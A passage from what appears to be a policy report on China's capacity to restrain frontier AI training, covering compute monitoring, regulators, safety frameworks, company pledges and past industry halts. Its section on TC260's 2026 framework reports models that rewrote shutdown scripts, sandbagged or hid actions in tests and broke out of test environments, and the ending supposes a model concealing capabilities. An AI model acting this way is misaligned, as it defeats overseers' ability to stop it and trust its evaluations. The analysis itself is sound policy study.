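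The record in computing gives Xie only weak support. Capacity more than doubled in the year to September 2026, in the middle of the campaign, and Shatian announced its island project nearly a year after the first NDRC warning. But Beijing was asking for more building at the same time, so neither is strong evidence that it *can't* restrain building. A mayor told both to "build an AI industry" and "don't rush in blindly" can reasonably decide that the warning is meant for other places.

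The central government has had more success when it has given specific orders. Its ban on foreign chips in state-funded projects raised costs and may have slowed development. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) interprets this as a willingness to accept short-term losses for the sake of independence. Beijing has also influenced where computing capacity is built. More than 80 per cent of AI capacity was in the eight national hubs by March 2026, according to CGTN (2026). Steering investment is easier than refusing it, since the western provinces gained from the policy.

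A cap on frontier training wouldn't require Beijing to stop every county from building a data centre, which its record with overcapacity suggests it would struggle to do. Regulators could start with the 52 sites that had more than 10,000 chips in June, most of which presumably have large and well-known owners or tenants. The number of such sites will grow as MIIT's plan goes ahead, so the job will be harder in 2030 than now.

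### Public computing as a way to control training

The programme that gives cities a stake in AI also gives the central government a way to monitor the computing power behind it. By the end of March 2026 a national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing power had connected 1,370 of the country's 1,880 EFLOPS, or 73 per cent, CGTN reports. In September MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

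Officials built these systems to reduce waste. Kong and Li (2026), in *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”*, describe a related project, the China Computing Net, which pools capacity across provinces so that work can go wherever there is room. A regulator could adapt such a system for restraint in three steps:

1. Look for a large group of chips that stays busy on one job for weeks, which is how a big training run would usually appear.
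2. Ask the operator who the customer is and whether it has a licence.
3. Tell the operator to cut off an unlicensed run, or give the chips to someone else.

State ownership would make it easier for China to ration computing than it would be for a country where private companies own all the data centres. The government can order the carriers that own a third of the country's data centre capacity to put conditions in their rental contracts. Cities and provinces can do the same through the centres they finance.

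The platform may show how busy a centre is but not what its customers are doing, and the NDRC acknowledged in June that the technology and procedures for monitoring and dispatch still needed breakthroughs. A laboratory might also try to split a training run between several sites, which a rule that applied only to single, very large clusters would not cover.

Computing power abroad is a larger gap in Beijing's oversight. Everlyn and colleagues expect the data centre capacity that big Chinese technology companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That forecast excludes hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies. A Chinese laboratory facing a cap at home could move a training run to one of these sites, where Beijing couldn't track it through its platform. Beijing could still punish the parent company in China, but it would first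 have to find out about the run.

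## Who can apply the brakes inside the Chinese state

Beijing could adapt its computing platform to enforce a limit on training, but someone would first have to order the limit. Most of the agencies with a say in that decision already have another job, either spreading AI or stopping it from weakening the Party.

### Agencies for speed and agencies for control

According to Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, the NDRC and MIIT, which carry out AI Plus, want speed, as do local governments that build computing centres. Lee says the internet regulator (CAC) and the state security ministry (MSS), which spies abroad and protects the Party's rule at home, want control.

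Chinese officials argue mostly about whether the spread of AI weakens the Party's control over information, data and social order, rather than about what a model can do. Americans, Lee writes, argue about speed against safety and worry about the model itself. The control agencies could get everything they want from the Chinese debate without restricting frontier training.

The camps overlap, as Lee acknowledges. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the CAC's chief engineer, Wu Dong, promised that China would keep prioritizing AI development until 2030. MIIT helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content, and its research academy, CAICT, plays a central role in safety evaluations and company safety pledges, according to *AI Safety in China #24* by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. So no ministry's main job would be to defend a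 proposal to limit frontier models, though such a proposal might find some support in each camp.

The science ministry, MOST, sits between the two. It helped issue China's trial rules on research ethics but has lost much of its influence over AI since 2017. A small community of frontier-safety researchers works in universities and at the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The army would matter too, but Lee finds little in its public doctrine to suggest that it would support restraint. In 2019 the army made "intelligentisation", the use of AI in warfare, a formal objective.

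### What the leadership has said

In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and said the technology brought unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks (quoted in Zhang Xin's *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*). His instructions put development first. Officials were to advance AI research, industry and applications "comprehensively", improve regulation, and keep the initiative in developing and governing AI.

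Other leaders had raised safety before then. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a passage on public safety. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, called this the first direct reference to AI safety in such a senior document. In January 2025 one of China's top seven officials warned at Davos about unrestrained competition in AI (Concordia AI, 2025).

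Xi's tone has since sharpened. On 8 July 2026 he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Nine days later, on his first visit to China's annual World AI Conference, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A Xinhua commentary added that the aim was not to shackle AI development.

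The 15th Five-Year Plan treats AI partly as a matter of national security. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Central Committee called for better laws, policies and ethical guidelines on AI, and listed AI with cyberspace, data, biology and nuclear technology among the fields where China should strengthen its security capabilities. But the plan sets no headline target for AI safety.

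These statements make it safer for an official to propose a limit on frontier models, because the official could quote Xi, but none of them orders such a limit.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

The fullest public account from the security agencies came on 13 September 2026, when the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in the CAC's magazine. Chen named six risks:

1. Political security. Hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours cheaply and stir up conflict.
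2. Cyberattacks. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it easier to find and exploit software flaws.
3. Espionage and leaks. Foreign agencies use AI to gather secrets, and Chinese users enter sensitive information into foreign AI products.
4. Technological monopoly. Countries with a lead use export controls and closed models to hold others back.
5. Social governance. Algorithms are opaque, responsibility for automated decisions is unclear, and the law lags behind.
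6. Warfare. The side with the better algorithms gains the initiative on the battlefield.

Chen's six risks do not include AI escaping human control. The closest is the point about automated decisions, which concerns who is to blame for them. Three of the risks (cyberattacks, monopoly and warfare) could even be used to argue for training stronger Chinese models, since Chen links the first two to foreign companies or governments that are ahead.

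Chen's proposals are mostly about supervision. They include closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and home-grown chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Chen also wants specific laws on AI research, development and use. A law on research and development could cover training runs, though Chen did not propose limiting them.

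The essay calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement" (translated by Cowhig in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026). The security requirement leaves room for restraint, because officials could stop a project that fails to meet it. But the dangers Chen describes come from people misusing AI or from foreign rivals. The MSS would probably need to see a model's capabilities as dangerous in themselves before it argued for a limit on training.

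### The tools that exist

China has five tools that officials could use for restraint.

| Tool | Does it bind? | Training or release? | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment | Yes, for services offered to the public in China | Release, plus some rules on training data | Require tests; delay or limit release |
| Ethics review | Yes, but the developer's own committee does the review | Both | Require tests; set conditions on training |
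| AI Safety Governance Frameworks | No | Both | Supply standards for tests and training rules |
| Emergency response | Yes, once the authorities give an order | Mainly systems in use | Shut down a service after something goes wrong |
| Company pledges | No | Mainly testing before release | Test models; in a few cases, stop work on an unsafe one |

None of these tools is publicly known to have stopped a model because of its capabilities. The closest case is the shutdown of some AI functions during the university entrance exam, which was meant to prevent cheating.

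Registration is the strongest of the five. Lee writes that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking the rules on political content than about any future capability threshold, because a violation could put them out of business. If the CAC began testing whether models help with weapons or hacking, companies would have the same reason to take those tests seriously. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count in Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, but only a few are capable enough to need the most demanding tests.

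Registration can come too late to restrain a model's development. The 2023 rules on generative AI, which regulators softened before they took effect, exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without registering it.

Ethics review comes earlier, before a project begins. MIIT and nine other bodies issued final rules for AI on 2 April 2026, which require companies, universities and research institutes to set up review committees (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). A committee could formally refuse to let a training run begin, but its members would be telling their own employer to give up a product, and they would need unusual independence or outside pressure to do that.

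A revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. Network operators that fail in their security duties can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are especially serious, as the law professor Zou Xuegeng explained in *Guangming Daily*. That is well under one per cent of the likely cost of the largest training runs. A frontier laboratory would fear losing its registration much more than the fine.

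The comprehensive AI law that the NDRC has promised could go further. Two groups of Chinese experts have written their own drafts, which set special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI. Both drafts also exempt some open-source AI. A broad exemption in the final law could cover many of China's most capable models, because their developers publish the weights.

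### Loss of control in the 2026 framework

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, contains the most detailed official discussion of loss of control. TC260 released it the day after Chen's essay. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026)). Earlier versions came out in 2024 and 2025. The Carnegie Endowment described the 2025 version as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, so the frameworks are better evidence of what experts think than of what the leadership has decided.

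In the preface to the new version, the drafters write that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn to optimise and improve themselves. They ask whether its speed and direction might go beyond what people can foresee and control. They also cite industry reports of models that:

- disabled or rewrote shutdown scripts in order to carry on with a task
- performed worse on purpose, or hid what they had done, after recognising that they were in a test
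- broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

The drafters warn that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust the results of safety tests. This seriously weakens the common view in Beijing that the state could deal with a rogue AI by shutting it down.

The drafters want prompt action on risks to human survival and research into shared rules for catastrophic risks. Their safety guidelines cover both developing and using models. They also propose grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, where they are used, and how widely. Unlike Chongqing's risk grades, which depend on the setting, these grades would let regulators treat a very capable model more strictly even when it does routine office work.

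Yet under the framework, innovation is also the "first" task, and regulators should tolerate mistakes in controlled trials. Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. The framework is voluntary, so a company could ignore its advice on loss of control without breaking the law.

China's emergency response for AI is less developed than official statements about it. Xi and TC260 both call for a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which suggests that they don't consider the current system complete. Concordia AI reports that when use of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, surged in early 2026, the cybersecurity authorities responded with a series of ad hoc warnings. The government can order a company to take a service offline, but that wouldn't stop others from running their own copies of an open model.

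### Company pledges and red lines

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments. They promised to look for severe dangers by attacking their own models, to be open about what frontier models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures for safety, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The text closely resembles the Seoul Commitments, an international pledge from earlier that year. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among that pledge's original signatories.

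Zhipu and the other companies that signed in Seoul also voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul Commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. In November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", which sounds close to the self-improvement that TC260's drafters worry about.

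DeepSeek was not among the Chinese companies that restated their domestic commitments in July 2025. It reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but doesn't publish the results. It was one of three companies to receive a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), along with xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. Poor safety practice is evidently not unique to China, but the Chinese pledges give outsiders no way to check whether a company has kept them.

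Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than the companies. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks they consider intolerable. Under the framework, crossing a red line should lead to a suspension of development or deployment. In its first evaluations, the laboratory found that recent frontier models had crossed some yellow lines but no red ones.

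A year later, Concordia AI launched a new version of its own monitoring platform and reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold (*AI Safety in China*). Developers have no legal duty to stop when a model crosses either organisation's threshold, and can still release it.

### How much authority the safety researchers have

Lee writes that the frontier-risk community appears to have "far less institutional authority" than the security and industrial agencies. This is right about formal power, since the researchers can't sign a regulation, withhold chips or refuse to register a model. They also struggled for attention at the government-backed World Internet Conference in November 2025. Experts discussed frontier risks there, but the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety, according to Concordia AI.

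They do have access to people with power. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a standards group whose vice-chairs include people from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre and a research institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*).

Researchers also have a voice through the China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in early 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. The Carnegie Endowment found their claim of government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear.

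Some of their concerns have reached official texts. In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University joined foreign scientists in London to sign a statement on AI-driven cyber and biological attacks. It warned that groups with limited technical skill could gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026). By September, TC260's framework covered the spread of hacking ability as well as models that resist shutdown. The November warning in the Party journal *Qiushi* went further, describing an "intelligence explosion" in which AI develops goals at odds with human expectations. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative, jacquesthibs reports.

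It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused, since officials could also read about foreign incidents themselves. Still, Lee's claim seems truer of the researchers' authority than of their influence. They have probably helped change how the state describes the danger, but there is no public sign that they have changed a decision about a particular model.

### From a warning to an order

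Suppose the Shanghai laboratory tested a new Chinese model and found that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Judging by the powers each body has, the response would probably go like this:

1. The laboratory would warn the developer and its contacts in government. It couldn't delay the launch itself.
2. The CAC could hold up the model's registration. That would keep the service from the Chinese public, and the CAC could do it quietly, without a new policy. It might not stop the developer from using the model internally or publishing its weights abroad.
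3. A rule on future training runs would involve other ministries. The NDRC and MIIT would have a say in the draft, and could press for a higher threshold or exemptions for favoured companies.
4. The Party centre would settle any serious disagreement. The MSS could be decisive here, especially if it reported that terrorists or foreign spies might exploit the model.
5. The NDRC, MIIT and state-owned telecoms carriers would then help enforce the rule, because they run or oversee much of the computing power.

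A single agency could therefore initiate pre-release testing or a delay in release. Conditions on training would need cooperation from ministries that benefit from rapid AI development, and a halt would almost certainly need an order from Xi. Even if MIIT opposed a training limit and was overruled, it could still control much of the information needed to enforce it.

### A brake awaiting a decision, or protection for the Party

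On a hopeful view, China already has most of what it needs to restrain AI development and only has to decide to use it. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) compares AI safety with climate change. Chinese leaders came to see climate change as a real danger to China, then began cutting emissions from steel and cement and shifting away from coal, which China has in abundance. Chan argues that AI safety likewise has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

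China's climate policy shows that Beijing can take on a costly long-term goal once its leaders believe in it. But that policy also gave China solar panels and electric cars to sell, and cut its dependence on imported oil. A limit on frontier training would bring no comparable new industry, so the decision to impose one would depend more on leaders' belief in the danger.

A more sceptical view is that the Party designed these tools to protect its own power, and that they do so. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Xi has called for human control of AI, and Lee makes a similar point by asking whose control that would be. The record so far supports the sceptical view, since regulators have used registration to police models' output and have left companies free to make models more capable.

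The sceptics are probably right about why the tools exist, but officials could still use them for other purposes. The CAC can already delay a product, and the effect on the company is much the same whether the reason is a political answer or a recipe for a weapon. For training, however, China has only voluntary guidelines, in-house ethics committees and a promised law, so a leadership that wanted to act quickly would have to improvise.

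Political control could also affect whether the leaders reach that decision. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that the debate is quiet because of control rather than consent. The same control would help Beijing silence companies that complained about a limit. But it could also make researchers and employees slower to report that a model was dangerous, especially if the leadership was proud of it.

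## When Beijing put safety or control before growth

China has no procedure for stopping a frontier training run, but its leaders have stopped or slowed other profitable industries, including some they had promised to build up. These cases run from nuclear power in 2011 to robotaxis and flying taxis in 2026. They give some idea of how much a growth commitment constrains the leadership once it wants something else.

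### A cycle of tightening and loosening

In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan proposed that China's leaders treat technology as a source of growth and regulate it lightly when they feel technologically vulnerable, then reassert control when they feel strong. In their account, a healthy economy also makes the damage from reasserting control easier to bear. Singer and Sheehan divide China's AI policy since 2017 into four periods.

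| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Level with America, or ahead in some fields | 8.4% growth in 2021 | Fines, investigations, first rules on algorithms |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022 | Looser rules |
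| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Unsettled |

If this is right, Beijing would be least willing to restrain AI while its laboratories trail American ones and more willing once they catch up.

Three completed periods are limited evidence, though. Confidence and growth rose together in the second period and fell together in the third, so neither period shows which mattered more. In the first, regulation stayed light even though growth was healthy, which suggests that feeling behind mattered more than the state of the economy.

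But there was also less to regulate in 2017. By the Crackdown period, algorithms were choosing the news and entertainment that hundreds of millions of people saw every day. The Party cares about controlling information, so it might have stepped in then regardless of how confident it felt about its technology.

### Technology firms and private tutoring

Beijing cracked down on technology firms without an accident to prompt it. The authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. State bodies also took board seats at some companies. Singer and Sheehan connect the crackdown to Xi's "common prosperity" campaign against inequality, and to a wider concern with political control around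 the Party's centenary in 2021.

These firms mattered to the 2017 plan, since Alibaba and Baidu were designing AI chips and paying for research. But the government targeted their finances, market power and handling of data, not their research. Even the CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms, which took effect in March 2022, dealt with what users saw and did not limit how capable an algorithm could be. Companies had to let people turn off personalised recommendations. They also had to promote "positive energy", a requirement too vague to enforce.

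Private tutoring suffered far more. *China’s new edtech restrictions prove its regulatory crackdown has few limits* (Chandler, 2021) reported that over a weekend in late July 2021, the government confirmed rules barring firms that taught the school curriculum from selling shares to the public, taking foreign capital or making a profit. Officials also stopped approving new tutoring companies in core subjects, according to Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site.

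When Beijing extended its regulatory campaign from tech to education, its stated aim was to reduce children's homework and hours of study. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, said in Quartz's *China is extending its regulatory storm from tech to education* that the timing also confirmed that the government intended to regain control of the economy and restructure it.

The losses were large and immediate:

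- New Oriental, the biggest tutoring company, lost about 70 per cent of its share price in a few days.
- An index of large Chinese firms listed in America fell 15 per cent in two days, its steepest drop in 13 years (Lau (2021), in *Pivot or else*).
- Class Central's *200K Layoffs, $100B Lost* later put the damage to the whole sector at about 200,000 jobs and $100 billion of market value.

Many of the tutoring jobs had gone to recent graduates, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cram school is out, forever. Why Chinese parents aren’t rejoicing*. Two years after the tutoring ban, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent. The ban was only one of many causes.

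Before the ban, the tutoring industry was worth roughly $100 billion. China's AI models and software frameworks brought in about $12 billion in 2025, so size alone would not protect frontier laboratories from a leadership that wanted to stop them.

However, tutoring is a poor test of lock-in, because the leadership sacrificed jobs and investors' money but didn't have to give up any of its own ambitions. China had no plan to lead the world in tutoring by 2030, as it does for AI, and no minister's reputation depended on the industry.

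### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC took the same approach in early 2023. In April it published draft rules for generative AI that would have made developers ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and everything their models produced. No developer could have met that standard, because language models learn from billions of web pages, many of them wrong, and also make mistakes of their own.

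Academics held roundtables and published suggested changes to the draft. Baidu, which had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month earlier, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The final rules came out in July and adopted many of the experts' suggestions, and technical standards later gave companies a clearer way to comply. Beijing also put off its plan for a comprehensive AI law. Singer and Sheehan call the pushback unprecedented and attribute the retreat to pressure on the leadership from American technology and a weak economy.

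This is the clearest case of Beijing choosing growth and catching up over control, and it took three months. The leadership gave tutoring companies no hearing comparable to the one AI developers got, presumably because it wanted what the developers were making.

Other AI rules would not necessarily be softened in the same way. The April draft set requirements that were impossible to meet, so it needed some softening before anyone could enforce it. The CAC kept its power to hold back services that failed on political content, and complying was still a burden. A laboratory can at least pass a test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, though companies would probably still call the test impossible if it made them miss a launch date.

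### The cycle in 2025 and 2026

Singer and Sheehan found 2025 hard to predict because the two causes they use to explain China's AI rules conflicted for the first time since 2017. DeepSeek had restored China's confidence, which should have led to tighter control. But the economy was weak, and first-quarter venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups was down nearly half from a year earlier, which should have led to looser rules.

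Singer and Sheehan saw early signs of tighter control. Regulators adopted rules on labelling AI-generated content. Officials in Zhejiang reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees handed in their passports. Singer and Sheehan expected more control if the economy improved.

The economy did not improve much, and the State Council lowered its growth target for 2026. Beijing still tightened its rules on AI, adding ethics reviews in April and rules for agents in May, while promoting adoption through AI Plus as hard as ever.

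That outcome is consistent with the model, but almost any other would be too, because the two causes pushed in opposite directions. Confidence is also hard to measure. In 2026 Chinese officials could point to billions of downloads of Chinese models, but also to a shortage of computing power. An observer who infers that Beijing feels confident from its tighter rules is arguing in a circle.

Keeping DeepSeek's engineers in China and vetting its investors protects Chinese technology from foreigners. A government would do that to win an AI race, so tighter control of a laboratory does not necessarily make restraint more likely.

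The cycle explains the general mood of policy over several years better than it explains when officials stop something. Accidents are often a better guide to those decisions, and the first example comes from another country.

### Nuclear power after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Five days later the State Council, at a meeting chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao, suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered inspections of existing ones (Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011)).

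China had committed to expanding nuclear power under a 2007 plan that called for 40 gigawatts of capacity by 2020. After the Fukushima accident, the government still called nuclear energy indispensable, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *China responds to Fukushima* (2012). But it would not approve new projects until it had a safety plan, and it ordered changes to the long-term development plan.

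The review was more than a formality. By the end of 2011, inspectors had reported no major breaches of the safety rules, and the nuclear regulator had submitted its inspection report and a draft safety plan. The State Council could have ended the halt then, but on 8 February 2012 it declined to approve either document and asked for changes, according to the Belfer Center's *China's Nuclear Energy Industry One Year After Fukushima*. It approved them a few months later, about 15 months after the halt began.

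China froze approvals of new nuclear plants until October 2012, 19 months after the Fukushima accident. The State Council then promised a "steady" return, with a small number of projects a year and only the newer "Generation III" reactor designs (World Nuclear News, *China's emerging nuclear power policy*). It also restricted new plants to the coast (Yurman 2012, *China restarts approvals of new nuclear reactor construction projects*), so inland provinces that wanted one still had to wait.

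Of all the cases, this one most resembles a limit on frontier training. Officials stopped new projects in a favoured industry but let existing plants run, much as they might stop new training runs but leave current models in use. They later replaced the halt with conditions. They also acted before anything had gone wrong in China.

The halt shocked foreign reactor companies and their investors, but the State Council could lose a year and a half and still expect to meet its 2020 target. China had been building so fast that it was on course to reach that target in 2015, according to NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*. The promise to lead the world in AI by 2030 leaves no such room for delay if leading means having the best model.

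A halt on new nuclear plants was also easy to impose. Every new plant already needed state approval, so the government only had to stop granting it. Reactors take years to build, so a pause in approvals had little immediate effect on the electricity supply. A better reactor abroad also doesn't reduce a Chinese reactor's output, whereas a Chinese AI laboratory can lose customers within weeks of a rival's launch.

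Evidence from 2026 suggests that a foreign AI accident might not affect Beijing as Fukushima did. TC260's drafters cited reports of models breaking into real outside systems, but Beijing did not suspend anything in response. Those incidents did not empty whole towns on live television, however, and an AI disaster on the scale of Fukushima might change more minds than troubling test results.

### Assisted driving after the Xiaomi crash

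Smart cars are an example closer to AI. In February 2020, 11 Chinese ministries and commissions set a goal of mass-producing "level 3" cars by 2025. These cars drive themselves in some conditions but need a person ready to take over. Most cars on Chinese roads have a simpler system that steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible.

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed at high speed, killing three people (ETSC, *China bans public beta testing of automated driving systems*, 2025). The car had been in an assisted-driving mode. According to early findings reported by GDN Online, the driver took control seconds before the car hit a concrete post at 97 kilometres an hour.

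On 16 April MIIT called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers. It banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver-assistance features and told the industry to expect tighter rules on upgrades, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Carmakers could no longer use customers to test unfinished software. The police also warned that false advertising could bring fines of five to ten times the advertisement's cost.

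Officials had begun to tighten the rules on assisted driving before the crash, which then made them go faster and further. On 25 February, more than a month before the crash, MIIT and the market regulator issued a notice on assisted driving and software updates (CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*). It required carmakers to report updates to the government and get approval before sending out major changes. MIIT said the April meeting was meant to clarify these rules, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*.

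A permanent standard for driver assistance systems took longer. China's State Council published a draft through MIIT in September 2025. Regulators issued the final version in mid-2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the crash. It sets minimum requirements for how the systems work, what data they record and how carmakers train their customers (Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026)).

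Adoption of assisted driving kept rising. It was in 62.6 per cent of new passenger cars sold between January and July 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *The penetration rate of passenger cars with combination driving assistance systems* (2025), and in about 70 per cent in 2026. Carmakers lost some advertising slogans and sent out updates somewhat more slowly. Sales might have grown faster without the rules, or the rules may have reassured buyers.

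The most useful precedent for frontier AI is the rule that carmakers must get a regulator's approval before they release major software updates to customers. This is essentially testing before release. MIIT, the ministry that enforces the rule, also promotes the industry, so it evidently can regulate a sector it wants to grow when the rules make the product easier to trust.

But a faulty driving system mainly endangers people on the road, and engineers can fix it without making it less capable. So the rules never forced MIIT to choose between a safer industry and a more advanced one, whereas a limit on AI training could.

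### Robotaxis and flying taxis in 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, stranding passengers and blocking traffic. MIIT and two other agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review the cars' safety. The government also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, according to people quoted in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The government suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan while it investigated.

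China's leadership froze robotaxi permits even though Chinese robotaxi companies compete abroad with Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, and it wants them to win. It had also frozen permits for several months from late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that robotaxis would take taxi drivers' jobs.

Neither freeze lasted long. Officials finished the 2026 review in late June, and at least some cities began issuing permits again in July (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026)). During the freeze, Pony.ai and WeRide, two of Baidu's competitors, kept to their expansion plans and had added hundreds of cars since the start of the year, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). Some of those cars may have gone into service before the freeze or under existing permits.

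Shenzhen hardly paused either. On 25 May, during the freeze, the city passed rules to prepare for driverless taxis across its whole area (Trivium China's *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis* (2026)). One of the first new permits in July was for trials there. A local government that expects a national limit to be temporary has good reason to keep preparing for its end, and Shenzhen's expectation proved correct.

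The outage did lead to new rules. CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that in August the government announced safety standards for autonomous vehicles, which will apply from July 2027 and require a way to override and deactivate the vehicles. As with the nuclear halt, a short stop was followed by longer-lasting conditions.

Flying taxis may be a harsher case. The government treats the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and small electric aircraft, as an emerging pillar industry. On 26 June 2026, a two-seat light aircraft hit Citic Tower, the tallest building in Beijing's business district, according to Hu Minghe of the business site Bamboo Works. From the end of that month, regulators grew more cautious about the whole industry, and approvals, deliveries and commercial flights slowed. The timing suggests a connection, although the plane was not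 one of the new electric aircraft.

EHang, which makes pilotless passenger aircraft, withdrew its 2026 revenue forecast of 600 million yuan without replacing it after tighter regulation left the outlook for its passenger business unclear (Caixin's *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026)). Its revenue in the first half of the year was 104 million yuan, a quarter less than a year earlier. Tighter regulation can't explain all of that decline, because sales had already slumped in the first quarter. Regulators have let the industry move ahead with cargo, which puts fewer people at risk, according to Caixin's *Cautious Regulators Steer China’s Flying Vehicle Industry to Prioritize Cargo Over Commuters* (2026). An AI regulator could similarly allow a powerful model into some uses before others.

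### How the cases differ from frontier AI

The cases differ in ways that affect how far they apply to a limit on frontier AI.

| Case | Trigger | Favoured industry? | Foreign rival? | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear approvals, 2011 | Accident abroad | Yes | Not in any urgent sense | 19 months, then lasting conditions |
| Technology firms, 2020–22 | Political concerns | Partly | Yes, though leaders felt confident | About two years |
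| Private tutoring, 2021 | Social and political aims | No | No | No end date |
| Draft AI rules, 2023 | Worries about content | Yes | Yes, and it was ahead | Softened within three months |
| Assisted driving, 2025 | New rules, then a fatal crash | Yes | Yes | Lasting rules, no halt |
| Robotaxis, 2026 | Mass breakdown | Yes | Yes | About three months, then new standards |
| Flying taxis, 2026 | Probably an air crash | Yes | Not an obvious one | Unresolved in late August |

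Beijing usually chose mild or brief limits in fields where a foreign rival was close or ahead. Its longest and most damaging interventions were in nuclear power and tutoring, where it was not in an urgent race. The main exception is the crackdown on technology firms, which came when many in the Party thought China had caught up.

Seven cases can't prove that rivalry explains why some halts were shorter than others. Fukushima was a far worse accident than a hundred stalled taxis, so a longer halt made sense regardless of rivalry. The robotaxi freeze might have lasted a year if the cars had killed someone.

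Timing is a more serious problem for anyone hoping that a warning alone would lead China to restrain AI. In most of the safety cases, officials took their strongest action after a highly visible accident. The nuclear halt was a precaution, but it came only after a disaster in Japan. The February 2025 notice on assisted driving is the best example of early action, but it was also the mildest measure. Frontier AI might not cause a small, visible accident before a serious one. A model that hides its capabilities during tests could look safe until it did serious harm.

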